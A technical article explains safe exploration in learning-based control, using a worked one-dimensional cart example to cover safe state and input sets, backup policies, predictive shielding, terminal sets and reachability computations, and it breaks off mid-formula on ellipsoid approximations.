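# Safe exploration in control systems: checking exploratory actions with a predictive model

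## Exploration, constraints and the set of safe inputs

Safe exploration is the problem of learning to control a system by trial and error while keeping every trial within required limits. It arises when a controller improves from its own experience on real equipment, such as a robot arm, an aircraft or a chemical reactor. The controller has to apply a different command to find out whether it works better, and a badly chosen command can do damage that later learning cannot repair. One family of methods uses a predictive model, a set of equations that forecast the system's response, to check each unfamiliar command before the equipment receives it. These methods combine control theory, which designs controllers from equations and proves guarantees about them, with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour from the results of its own actions.

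### States, inputs and policies

The state of a system is the set of quantities that describe it at a given moment. For a drone, these include position, velocity and tilt. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) presents a simulation of a four-rotor drone whose state has twelve numbers. The input is the command applied to the system at that moment, which for this drone consists of four numbers. In reinforcement learning, the input is called an action. A disturbance is anything else that affects the system's motion, such as a gust of wind or an error in the model.

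In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a survey comparing the vocabularies of the two fields, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) divide time into steps and write the next state as a function of the current state, the input and the disturbance. A policy, or control rule, maps each state to an input. A constraint is a limit on states or inputs that must hold at every time step. For example, a car must stay in its lane, and a motor must not exceed its maximum torque.

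A system with a single state and a single input is enough to show most of what follows:

next state = 1.2x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1, |u| ≤ 0.2 and |x| ≤ 1

Here x is the state, u the input and w the disturbance. For example, x could be the lean, in scaled units, of a pole balanced on a small cart. Left alone, the lean grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step. The cart's motor is weak, so its push u cannot exceed 0.2 in either direction, and a draught w changes the lean by at most 0.1 in either direction. The constraint is that the lean never exceeds 1. *Polyhedral control design* (Houska, Müller and Villanueva, 2025) surveys methods for systems of the same form with many states, where one matrix replaces the 1.2 and another multiplies the input.

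### Why learning needs unfamiliar inputs

Reinforcement learning starts from a number that scores behaviour. Each step incurs a cost L(x, u), or earns a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed. The score of a policy is the expected sum of all its costs, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less:

J = expected value of L(x₀, u₀) + γL(x₁, u₁) + γ²L(x₂, u₂) + …

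The learner looks for the policy with the lowest J, and most methods work from observed transitions, without a detailed model. Q-learning estimates a function Q(x, u), the total cost of applying u in state x and acting optimally from then on, and picks the input with the lowest estimate. Policy gradient methods estimate from the data how to change the policy's parameters to lower J, and adjust them in that direction. A neural network often represents the Q function or the policy. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that such networks offer few ways to verify what the controller will do or to impose hard limits on the state.

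None of this works if the learner only repeats what it already does. Suppose the designer of the balancing cart did not know the coefficients and wrote the system as next state = ax + bu + w, and the controller always applied u = −0.4x. Every observation would then obey next state = (a − 0.4b)x + w, so even plentiful data would determine only the combination a − 0.4b, which equals 0.8. The true pair a = 1.2, b = 1 fits, but so do a = 1.6, b = 2 and a = 0.8, b = 0, and in the last of these the input has no effect. The candidates predict different next states only when the input departs from the policy. A departure of 0.2, for example, shifts the next state by 0.2b. Rantzer (2026) makes the same point for larger systems in *Minimax optimal dual control*, where the effect of the input stays hidden until the controller applies one.

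A controller may need to explore even when the system's equations are known exactly, because the objective function may be unknown. For example, a plant operator may know exactly how a reactor's temperature responds to the heater but not know which temperature profile gives the best product.

Exploration is the difference between the input applied and the input the current policy would choose. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (Gros and Zanon, 2019) describes a common way to produce it, which is to add a random disturbance to an otherwise deterministic policy. This method does not take the constraints into account.

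### Now, on average, and at all future times

Researchers use the word "safe" for requirements of very different strength, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

The weakest safety condition is that the constraint holds now. At x = 0.9, the cart meets its constraint of 1. If it pushes back as hard as it can at each step, with u = −0.2, and the draught works against it with w = 0.1, the next state is 0.98, which is still allowed, but the one after that is 1.076, which is not. No input available at 0.9 could have ruled out this violation, even though the constraint held there.

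A different requirement is that the constraint holds on average. The usual setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, a model with states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second running cost, which counts violations, and a budget that the expected total of this cost must not exceed. If each step in violation costs 1 and the budget is 0.1 per run, a policy that breaks the constraint for a single step in one run out of ten is within budget, even if that violation is a crash. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a bound on expected cost permits rare catastrophic failures on individual runs. A budget of zero would rule out such failures, since a cost that is never negative can only average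 zero if violations have probability zero. Oh and colleagues regard their own requirement, that failure has probability zero, as this limiting case.

Brunke and colleagues describe a level of safety between hard constraints and mere encouragement, at which each constraint holds with a chosen probability at each time step. Even when that probability is high, a violation can be likely over a long run. At 99 percent per step, if violations were independent, only about 37 percent of 100-step runs would be free of them. Wabersich and Zeilinger instead fix one probability for the whole run, so that all steps together must satisfy the constraints with at least that probability. They also remark that most work on safe reinforcement learning uses weaker notions, such as constraint satisfaction one step ahead and in expectation.

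The strongest requirement is that the constraint holds now and that some way of acting can keep it holding at every later step, whatever disturbances occur. This sense of "safe" matters for checking exploratory inputs on real equipment, but it is not always appropriate. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as collisions, attitude limits in aerospace and voltage limits in power systems. Soft constraints, which penalize violations, suit exploration in simulation, limits that express preferences, and violations from which the system can recover, such as going slightly too fast. The review recommends combining soft penalties during training with a hard filter during execution. This is sensible when training happens in a simulator, but a controller that learns on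 the machine itself has no separate phase in which a violation is harmless.

### The safe state set

Control theory uses invariance to reduce the requirement about all future times to a condition on a single step. A set of states is invariant under a policy if, from any state in the set, the policy keeps the next state in the set for every admitted disturbance. The following step then also starts in the set, so the state never leaves it. If every state in the set also satisfies the constraints, and the policy uses only allowed inputs, the constraints hold at all future times.

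A weaker requirement leaves the policy open and asks only that each state in the set have some allowed input that keeps the next state inside. Houska and colleagues call such a set robust control invariant. The union of two such sets is also robust control invariant, because a controller can use whichever set contains the current state. So if the constraints are bounded and at least one such set exists, there is a largest one that contains all the others. This is the safe state set, which consists of the states from which some control rule can satisfy the constraints at all future times.

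For the cart, a few lines of arithmetic find it. The system is symmetric, so it is enough to look at leans to the right, where x is positive. The best defence is full braking, u = −0.2, and the worst disturbance is w = 0.1. Together they give

next state = 1.2x − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.2x − 0.1

Under full braking, the worst-case next state is 1.2x − 0.1, which is no larger than x only if 0.2x ≤ 0.1, that is, if x ≤ 0.5. At 0.5, the lean's natural growth and the draught each add 0.1 and the brake takes away 0.2, so the state doesn't change. From 0.5 + e, the worst-case next state is 0.5 + 1.2e, so the excess e grows by a fifth at each step. Under sustained worst-case disturbances, a state that starts at 0.6 therefore passes the limit of 1 at the ninth step, even with full braking throughout.

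So nothing beyond 0.5 is safe. To show that everything up to 0.5 is safe, it takes one policy that works there, and u = −0.4x does. Substituted into the equation, it gives

next state = 1.2x − 0.4x + w = 0.8x + w

If |x| ≤ 0.5, the next state is at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 in size, so the interval is invariant. The input is at most 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which the motor can deliver. The safe state set is therefore exactly the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, which is half as wide as the constraint allows.

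The disturbance also shrinks the safe set. With no draught, full braking would hold the cart at any lean up to 1, but a draught of up to 0.15 would reduce the safe interval to 0.25 on either side. The set depends on the bound placed on w, which is an assumption about the world, and safety is no longer guaranteed if a gust exceeds that bound. Brunke and colleagues make the general point that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure built into the problem statement.

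The rule u = −0.4x is an example of a known safe policy, a control rule already shown to satisfy the constraints from a stated set of starting states. The slightly gentler rule u = −0.3x has no such set. It turns the system into next state = 0.9x + w, which most engineers would call stable because the state settles back towards zero whenever the draught stops. But seven successive pushes of 0.1, starting from x = 0, carry the state to about 0.52, and from there no rule can guarantee a return.

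### The safe input set

A learner chooses inputs, so it needs to know which inputs are safe. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad distinguish the constraint, which applies to the present step, from the safe input set, which varies with the state. Choosing from this set at every step keeps the constraint satisfied at all times. Gros and Zanon define an input as safe if the present step satisfies the constraints and some policy exists under which every state the system could later reach also satisfies them. Oh and colleagues consider only the next step and define an input as safe if every possible next state lies in the largest invariant safe set.

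For a system like the cart, the two definitions give the same set of safe inputs. If the next state is certain to be in the safe state set, then by the definition of that set, some policy can keep the system safe from there on. Conversely, if such a policy exists, the next state must be in the set. Once the safe state set is known, the definition based on the next state is easier to compute with.

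For the cart, the next state must satisfy |1.2x + u + w| ≤ 0.5 for every draught up to 0.1. The draught can use up 0.1 of the room, which leaves |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.4. For x between 0 and 0.5, and with the limit of the motor, this means

−0.2 ≤ u ≤ the smaller of 0.2 and 0.4 − 1.2x

At x = 0 the second bound is 0.4, more than the motor can give, so the whole range from −0.2 to 0.2 is safe. At x = 0.4 the bound is 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08, so the motor must push the cart back by at least 0.08. At x = 0.5 the bound is −0.2, which equals the motor's limit, so −0.2 is the only safe input. Subtracting the known safe policy's input from the safe inputs gives the exploration allowed in each state.

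| State x | Input of the policy −0.4x | Safe inputs | Exploration allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| 0.4 | −0.16 | −0.2 to −0.08 | −0.04 to 0.08 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 only | none |

For negative states, the signs reverse. States outside the safe set have no safe inputs. At x = 0.6, for example, the formula requires an input of −0.32 or less, but the motor's lowest input is −0.2.

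Many unsafe inputs cause no immediate violation. For example, applying u = 0.2 at x = 0.4 puts the next state between 0.58 and 0.78, below the limit of 1, so a check that looked only one step ahead would pass the input. If the draught is at its worst at every step, the state exceeds the limit at the fifth step, even though the brake has been fully on since the second. An engineer reading the log would see that the violation occurred while the controller was responding correctly.

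Random exploration runs into this quickly. Suppose the controller applies −0.4x plus noise of up to 0.1 in either direction, which is modest by the standards of reinforcement learning. If the noise and draught are both at their worst, the state goes from x = 0 to 0.2, 0.36, 0.488 and then 0.59, which is outside the safe set. This sequence is unlikely in any one attempt, but learning takes a great many attempts. Near x = 0 the same noise is harmless, and according to the table twice as much would be safe. At x = 0.5 no noise is safe, so a fixed limit that is safe in every state would have to be zero. Computing the safe input set makes it possible to vary the limit with the state and allow more exploration where it is safe.

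The cart's set of safe inputs can be written as a one-line formula. This is rarely possible for larger systems, and Gros and colleagues warn that computing the set explicitly can be prohibitively difficult. In those cases, controllers usually test individual inputs by predicting their effects.

### Where the idea came from

In 1960 the Soviet control theorist A. A. Feldbaum introduced the term dual control for the conflict between controlling a system and learning about it. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, explain that a good input must combine probing, which improves knowledge of the system, with caution, which keeps control stable, and that too much of either undermines the other. The same conflict later appeared in machine learning as exploration versus exploitation, and researchers in the two fields recognised their common ground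 in the early 1990s. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) identifies Feldbaum's idea with what is now called Bayesian reinforcement learning. By treating the unknown parameters as part of the state, dual control takes into account future observations as well as the past ones that ordinary adaptive control adjusts to.

Dual control is still an active research subject. In Rantzer's simulation of an unstable system with two states, the controller stays idle for the first three steps, when exploring is not worthwhile. It then randomises its input for one step and quickly learns the unknown parameters. Rantzer proves a bound on the accumulated squared states and inputs relative to the accumulated disturbance. This bound limits the total but sets no limit that every step must respect. Dual control explains when probing is worthwhile, but constraints are needed to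 determine which probes are permissible.

A more direct ancestor came from software engineering for control systems. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented a method for installing new controllers while the plant kept running, and demonstrated it on a vapour deposition process used to make semiconductors. Wabersich and Zeilinger trace the modern safety filter back to this work, in which a principled rule switches between a safety controller and an experimental one. The experimental controller doesn't need its own proof, because the guarantee depends on the safety controller and on switching to it in time.

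*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) made safe exploration a named problem in AI safety. Amodei and colleagues observed that common exploration strategies choose actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically, and so make no attempt to avoid danger. Engineers often hard-code a way to avoid it, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but doubted that it would work for an agent running a power grid. Two of the research directions they listed lead directly to predictive checking. In "bounded exploration", an agent moves freely inside a region known to be safe, and a model predicts whether an action would take it outside. In "trusted policy oversight", an agent may take any action from which a trusted policy can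 recover. For example, a helicopter may dive as long as it can pull out in time. For the cart, the trusted policy is u = −0.4x, and the safe inputs in the table are exactly those from which it can recover.

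## Why an action outside the known safe policy is hard to verify

A safety proof for a policy covers only the trajectories that policy produces. For the cart, the proof for u = −0.4x applies to the equation next state = 0.8x + w. If the controller adds exploration e, the equation becomes next state = 0.8x + e + w, which the proof does not cover. At x = 0.5, any positive e can push the next state above 0.5.

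The policy's safety proof holds from every starting state between −0.5 and 0.5. If the controller explores for one step and the next state is certain to lie in that interval, the policy can take over and its proof applies again. A new argument is therefore needed only for the steps from the exploratory input to a state that the existing proof covers. For the cart, this takes one line of arithmetic. In most systems, nobody knows the exact set of safe states, and the argument has to cover many steps.

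*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) explains why proving a learned policy safe before using it is often infeasible. The proof has to cover every state, so the work can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and a failed proof gives no way to repair the policy. Successful test runs are weak evidence of safety. Bastani trained a neural network to drive a cart while keeping the pole on it within 0.15 radians of upright. The network stayed within this limit throughout runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, but in runs of 1,000 steps almost none of the states it visited were safe. Bastani instead checks safety during operation, for the current state only, which takes far less work than a proof for all states.

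### Following every possible next state

Gros and Zanon turn their definition of a safe input into a test for a single input u in a single state x. The test collects all the states that could come next, chooses a backup policy to take over from there, and works out which states are possible after each further step:

X₁ = all states that can follow x when the controller applies u

Xₖ = all states that can follow a state in Xₖ₋₁ when the backup policy chooses the input

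The input passes if the constraints hold at the present step and some backup policy exists under which they also hold for every state in every reachable set Xₖ, paired with the input the backup would apply there. Gros and Zanon's reachable sets include every state with a positive probability density, so a rare gust counts as much as a common one.

For the cart, the reachable sets are intervals. At x = 0.4, the known safe policy chooses −0.16, and exploration may add between −0.04 and 0.08. At the upper end, u = −0.16 + 0.08 = −0.08. The next state is 0.4 plus the draught, so X₁ runs from 0.3 to 0.5. Under the backup u = −0.4x, X₂ runs from 0.14 to 0.5 and X₃ from 0.012 to 0.5. All later sets stay between −0.5 and 0.5, where the backup is known to be safe, so the input passes the check.

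Without disturbances, each of these sets would shrink to a point and a single simulated trajectory would be enough. Bastani's method can rely on a single trajectory because it assumes known dynamics with no randomness. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random disturbances, but Goodall (2026) objects in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* that the extension uses heuristics that break the guarantee. For larger systems, the sets have complicated shapes, so controllers usually enclose them in simpler ones such as ellipsoids.

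### A delayed violation

Suppose the exploration at x = 0.4 is +0.1, slightly above the limit of 0.08. The input is −0.06, and the next state lies between 0.32 and 0.52. This whole range is well within the constraint of 1, but 0.52 is outside the safe state set. If the worst-case draught persists from there, even immediate full braking cannot bring the state back.

| Steps after the exploratory input | State under full braking and the worst draught |
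|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 |
| 6 | 0.550 |
| 11 | 0.624 |
| 16 | 0.808 |
| 18 | 0.944 |
| 19 | 1.032 |

The constraint breaks 18 steps after the state reaches 0.52.

Trial runs would rarely reveal the problem. If all draughts between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, this input would carry the state past 0.5 only one time in ten. Even from 0.52, full braking would bring the state back below 0.5 at the next step 88 percent of the time. An engineer watching a hundred such runs would probably conclude that an exploration of 0.1 is harmless.

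Predicting more steps ahead catches more unsafe inputs, but no fixed number of steps catches all of them. A check that required |x| ≤ 1 at every predicted step would have to predict 19 steps to catch this input. With an exploration of 0.081, the state can reach 0.501, and the violation comes 35 steps after that. Inputs closer to the limit take even longer to cause a violation. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar objection to an earlier method that corrected a learner's actions to prevent immediate harm but ignored their long-term consequences.

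The usual solution is a terminal set, a set of states in which a known rule keeps the system safe indefinitely. The check follows the reachable sets for a limited number of steps and requires the last one to lie inside the terminal set. For the cart, the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 could serve as the terminal set. For larger systems, the terminal set is often only a small region around a resting point, where a simple linear controller works. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small terminal set can be enough, because planning several steps ahead enlarges the region from which the controller can guarantee safety.

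### The choice of backup policy

An input counts as safe if some backup policy exists. One working backup therefore proves that the input is safe, but one failed backup doesn't prove that it is unsafe, since another might have worked. The exploration of +0.1 is an exception because no policy can do better than full braking at 0.52, so if full braking fails, every backup fails. In a system with many states, the best backup policy is seldom known. A failed test then doesn't show whether the input is safe, and the controller has to treat it as unsafe.

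Three linear backups for the cart give very different results:

| Backup | States from which it is safe | Inputs it certifies at x = 0 | Inputs it certifies at x = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3x | none | none | none |
| −0.4x | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to −0.08 |
| −0.7x | −0.286 to 0.286 | −0.186 to 0.186 | none |

The rule −0.3x is not safe from any state, so with it as the backup, the test rejects every input, even u = 0 with the pole upright. The rule −0.7x corrects errors faster than −0.4x but reaches the motor's limit at a lean of only 0.286. A version that pushes at full strength beyond that point would be safe over the whole interval from −0.5 to 0.5, but it would no longer be linear, and Goodall's method uses simple backups such as linear controllers because they are easier to verify.

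Gros and Zanon write that the backup should ideally be the learned policy itself. After an exploratory input, the controller normally returns to the learned policy, so a prediction under any other rule describes a future that will probably not happen. If the learned policy could recover from a state and the backup could not, the test would reject a harmless input.

Checking safety under the learned policy is computationally difficult because, in Gros and Zanon's method, the policy solves an optimisation problem to choose each input. To propagate a set of states under it, the check would have to account for the solution at every state in the set, at every predicted step. Learning also keeps changing the policy, so a terminal set proved invariant under one version may not be invariant under the next. Designers therefore usually fix the backup policy in advance. Gros and Zanon describe choosing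 one that stabilises the system and, if possible, tuning it to keep the reachable sets small. A fixed backup makes the test more conservative but no less sound, because the controller can always switch to it.

The test is more conservative when the backup can recover from fewer states. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a backup that stops a vehicle, which prevents a collision only if the vehicle has enough distance left to brake. Bastani measured the effect in the cart experiment by splitting the backup into two parts: a linear controller that holds the pole steady near a resting point, and a neural network recovery policy trained to bring the system there. With both parts, the cart stayed safe and travelled further than with the linear controller alone, which confined it to the small region where that controller works.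 The cart travelled furthest without any safety check.

Newer methods compute or learn the backup. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) finds a backup by solving a separate reinforcement learning problem that penalizes constraint violations. The resulting policy is safe for the unknown system with high probability. *SAFTER* (2026) describes a method by Rabiee and Safari (2025) that trains a neural network as the backup to enlarge the set of states from which the system can recover within a fixed time. With a learned backup, the check can certify more inputs, but it still has to establish that the backup works.

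### Why the prediction needs feedback

A backup policy chooses each input after seeing the state. Predicting with a fixed list of inputs chosen in advance would make the reachable sets much too large, though it would be simpler.

For the cart, the draught spreads the next state by 0.1 either way. If the second input is fixed in advance, the system multiplies this spread by 1.2 and the draught adds another 0.1, so after two steps the spread is 0.22 either way. Suppose the terminal set is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, which is invariant under u = −0.7x because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. No fixed pair of inputs can guarantee that the state ends in this set, since the spread of 0.22 exceeds the set's half-width of 0.2. The check would therefore reject every input in every state, even at x = 0, where the motor's whole range is safe.

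The mistake is to assume that the controller will ignore its own measurements. As Koller and colleagues explain, a fixed sequence leaves out the later inputs that could correct deviations from the prediction. Gros and Zanon, like Koller and colleagues, therefore plan a trajectory without disturbances and add a correction proportional to the deviation from it. If z is the planned state and v the planned input, the cart's controller could apply

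u = v − 0.4(x − z)

The deviation x − z is then multiplied by 0.8 at each step, before the draught changes it by at most 0.1. After two steps it is at most 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.18, so the actual state x is in the terminal set if the planned state z ends within 0.02 of zero. The intervals around the planned states form a tube that contains every trajectory the draught could produce.

| Steps ahead | Half-width without feedback | With feedback −0.4 | With feedback −0.7 |
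|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.537 | 0.295 | 0.188 |
| 7 | 1.292 | 0.395 | 0.198 |

By the seventh step, the interval without feedback is wider than the range the constraint allows. With feedback of −0.7, the interval's half-width never exceeds 0.2.

The plan has to reserve part of the motor's strength for feedback. Over a long plan, deviations under the −0.4 correction may reach 0.5, and correcting them would take the motor's full 0.2, leaving nothing for the plan itself. The −0.7 correction needs at most 0.14, because it keeps deviations within 0.2.

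Even with feedback, planning further ahead can be counterproductive when the model is uncertain. Koller and colleagues simulated a controller exploring the dynamics of an inverted pendulum, which it only partly knew. Each exploratory input had to belong to a plan that returned the pendulum to a known safe region. With one-step plans, the controller could explore only slightly beyond that region. Four-step plans worked best. With five-step plans, the range of predicted final states was so large that the controller became too cautious and at first learned more slowly.

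### Repeating the check at every step

A learner explores thousands of times, so one safe exploratory input is not enough. A short induction extends the guarantee to all of them.

Bastani proves, by considering two cases, that a controller that starts with a safe continuation always has one. A safe continuation is a backup policy that would keep the constraints satisfied from now on. When the learner proposes an input, the controller tests whether a safe continuation exists from every state that could come next. If the input passes, the controller applies it and uses the continuation found by the test. If the input fails, the controller applies the backup's input instead, and the rest of the existing continuation remains valid from the next state.

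Like the experimental controller in the simplex architecture, the learned policy does not have to be proven safe. It can be any neural network, and it can change at any time. If an action fails the test, the learner loses one experiment, but the system is not put at risk.

When the continuation is a plan of limited length, each step shortens it, so a ten-step plan has nine steps left after the first. The controller can extend it by adding one step of the terminal set's rule. If the terminal set is invariant, the extended plan also ends inside it and is again a valid ten-step plan. So if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at the next step, a property called recursive feasibility. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) uses this property to show that if the problem has a solution at the start, the constraints hold at all later times.

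If each test is right only with high probability, the chances of error add up over many steps. Goodall divides a total allowed risk among the steps. For example, to keep the total within 1 percent over 1,000 steps, each step can have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of error. If a run has no fixed end, the risk allowed per step has to shrink over time so that the sum stays finite.

### When a premise fails

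The induction holds only if the system's true behavior stays within the model's error bound, a safe continuation exists at the start, the terminal set is invariant, the controller measures the state accurately enough, and the check finishes in time.

A wrong error bound does the most damage, because every prediction uses it. Suppose the draught can reach 0.12 but the model's bound is 0.1. The safe set then extends only to 0.4, but the check still accepts states up to 0.5. A cart at 0.5 breaks the constraint at the tenth step if the stronger draught persists, even with full braking. The usual remedy is to estimate the bound from data. Gros and Zanon require the predicted sets to contain every transition observed so far, but acknowledge that with finite data this gives safety only with a probability below 1.

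Learning can also break this premise by changing the model. Gros and Zanon let the learner adjust the model used for planning, and in one of their simulations the adjusted model improved performance without converging to the true system. An unrestricted update could therefore produce a model whose predicted sets no longer contain the real system's behavior, so Gros and Zanon allow only updates that keep all the recorded transitions inside the predicted sets. The computation grows with the amount of data, so they suggest keeping only the relevant transitions.

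The induction requires a safe continuation at the start, but at x = 0.6 the cart has no safe input for a test to find. Bastani, Goodall, and Koller and colleagues all avoid this problem by assuming that the system starts in a region where the backup is already known to work. That assumption does not help if an unexpectedly large disturbance later pushes the system out of the safe set. For such cases, *Predictive control barrier functions* adds a recovery mechanism and softens the constraints so that the planning problem has a solution from every state. This would work for the cart in calm air, where full braking takes it from 0.6 to 0.52 and then to 0.424, but in the worst draught the cart would still violate the constraint.

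A terminal set can fail in two ways, and only one is dangerous. If the designer wrongly believed that the interval from −0.6 to 0.6 was safe, the check would approve plans that end at 0.6, where no rule can guarantee safety. The milder failure occurs when the set is safe but not invariant. For example, if the rule for the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is u = −0.4x instead of u = −0.7x, the state can move from 0.2 to 0.26, outside the interval, although it never goes beyond 0.5. Extending an old plan by one step may then take it outside the terminal set, and the controller may find no new plan.

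*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) handles the milder failure by storing the last successful plan. If the controller finds no new plan, it carries out the rest of the stored one and then follows the terminal set's control rule until planning succeeds again. Koller and colleagues use the same fallback. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's work on nonlinear systems, the controller instead plans again over a shorter horizon, where the rest of the old plan is already a solution. The terminal set can then be any set of states already known to be safe, even if it is not invariant.

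Measurement errors matter because the prediction starts from the measured state. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.03, the true state could be 0.43 when the reading is 0.4. The check would allow u = −0.08, and the next state could then be as high as 0.536. Koller and colleagues propose starting the prediction from a set that contains the true state. For the cart, this lowers the highest safe input at a reading of 0.4 from −0.08 to −0.116, and the largest upward exploration from 0.08 to 0.044. This requires a limit on the sensor error. Goodall assumes normally distributed noise, which has no such limit, and so requires recovery only with high probability.

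If the check takes too long, the controller has to apply an input before the check finishes. Repeating the previous input is unsafe. If the cart applies −0.08 at x = 0.4, it can reach 0.5, and applying −0.08 again could take it to 0.62. Bastani suggests a time limit after which the proposed input counts as having failed. The controller then applies the backup's input, which has to be ready before the deadline. A linear backup is easy to compute in time, since for the cart it takes a single multiplication. A planned backup has to be stored in memory from the previous step.

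## Computing the set of safe inputs and what it costs

A controller can compute the set of safe states in advance, store it, and check each proposed input against it. Alternatively, it can store only the model and solve an optimisation problem each time it checks an input. Storing the set takes memory and a long computation before operation begins, while the optimisation takes time at every control step. Both approaches usually have to approximate, and the guarantee holds only if the approximation never accepts an unsafe input, though it may reject safe ones.

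Wrongly rejecting safe inputs is therefore a drawback of a method. These inputs are easy to measure for the cart, whose exact safe input set at x = 0.4 runs from −0.2 to −0.08.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The most direct computation starts with all the states that satisfy the constraint and removes the unsafe ones in rounds. Each round removes every state from which no input is guaranteed to lead to one of the remaining states at the next step.

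For the cart, suppose that the states with |x| ≤ c remain. Full braking keeps the worst-case next state, 1.2x − 0.1, within c only if x ≤ (c + 0.1)/1.2. Starting from c = 1, the half-width falls to 0.917, then 0.847, then 0.789. After k rounds it is

0.5 + 0.5/1.2ᵏ

This approaches the true value of 0.5 from above but never reaches it, so stopping early is dangerous. After ten rounds the set still contains x = 0.58, from which no rule can guarantee safety.

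Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does the same calculation with a number for each state instead of a yes or no. The number, V(x), is the smallest margin to the constraint that will ever occur if the controller always chooses the best input and the disturbance is always the worst. For the cart, the margin at x is 1 − |x|, and the recursion is

V₀(x) = 1 − |x|

Vₖ₊₁(x) = the smaller of 1 − |x| and max over u of min over w of Vₖ(1.2x + u + w)

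The safe states are those where V is at least zero. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. Once V is known, testing an input only requires looking up V at every possible next state. The input is safe if V is at least zero at all of them.

A computer usually stores V on a grid. The cart's grid has 50 cells between −1 and 1, each 0.04 wide. A cautious calculation keeps a cell only if a single input works for every state in it. The half-width of the kept region then falls from 1 to 0.88, 0.80 and so on, and settles at 0.48 after nine rounds. This loses the outer 4 percent of the safe states and lowers the highest input allowed at x = 0.4 from −0.08 to −0.10, though a finer grid would lose less.

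The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 50 points per dimension, two state variables need 2,500 cells, four need 6.25 million, and the twelve of a drone need about 2.4 × 10²⁰. Storing one eight-byte number per cell for the drone would take about two billion terabytes. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) describes Hamilton–Jacobi methods as scaling poorly with dimension. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021) lists several attempts to reduce the computation, including approximating the reachable sets from data or with polynomials.

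If the safe set is grown from the inside, the computation can stop at any time and the result is still safe. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash et al., 2019) starts from a small safe set and repeatedly adds every state from which some input is certain to lead into it. The robot has no equations for its own motion, so it bounds the outcome of an input using recorded outcomes of the same input in other states. If two states are a distance d apart, the same input leads to next states at most L·d apart, where the constant L limits how strongly the next state depends on the current one.

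Suppose the cart had no draught, the initial safe set were the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, and the only recorded transition were u = −0.2 taking x = 0.2 to 0.04. With the correct constant, L = 1.2, applying −0.2 at a higher x leads to at most 0.04 + 1.2(x − 0.2), which certifies states up to 0.333. A cautious guess of L = 2 certifies states only up to 0.28. Bıyık and colleagues note that overestimating the constant makes the method less efficient but doesn't invalidate it. Their algorithm also works on a finite grid, so the number of cells limits it in the same way.

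### Polytopes and ellipsoids

A grid is unnecessary if a formula can describe the set's shape. A polytope is a region with flat faces, such as a box, described by one linear inequality per face. If the system is linear and the constraints and disturbance set are polytopes, the states that remain after each round of removal also form a polytope, so there is no need to round to a grid. For the cart, the polytope is an interval, and each round takes one line of arithmetic.

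With more states, each round produces inequalities that involve both the state and the input, and the algorithm has to eliminate the input. The textbook method pairs every inequality that bounds an input from above with every inequality that bounds it from below. If there are 50 of each, one elimination can produce 2,500 new inequalities. Many are redundant, but the number that remain can still grow from round to round until the computation becomes impractical.

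In a given dimension, every ellipsoid takes the same amount of memory. In twelve dimensions it takes 90 numbers, 12 for its centre and 78 for its shape, whereas a box has 4,096 corners. However, ellipsoids often fit the safe set badly. If the true safe set were a cube, the largest ellipsoid inside it would fill 79 percent of the volume in two dimensions and only 0.03 percent in twelve.

Ellipsoids can also enclose reachable sets. Here they are too large rather than too small, and they include states that the system cannot reach. At each step, the set of possible disturbances adds to the set of deviations that earlier disturbances caused, and the sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid. If the matrices A and B describe the two ellipsoids, Frauenknecht and colleagues enclose their sum in an ellipsoid with the matrix

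C = (1 + 1/β)A + (1 + β)B, with β = √(trace A / trace B)

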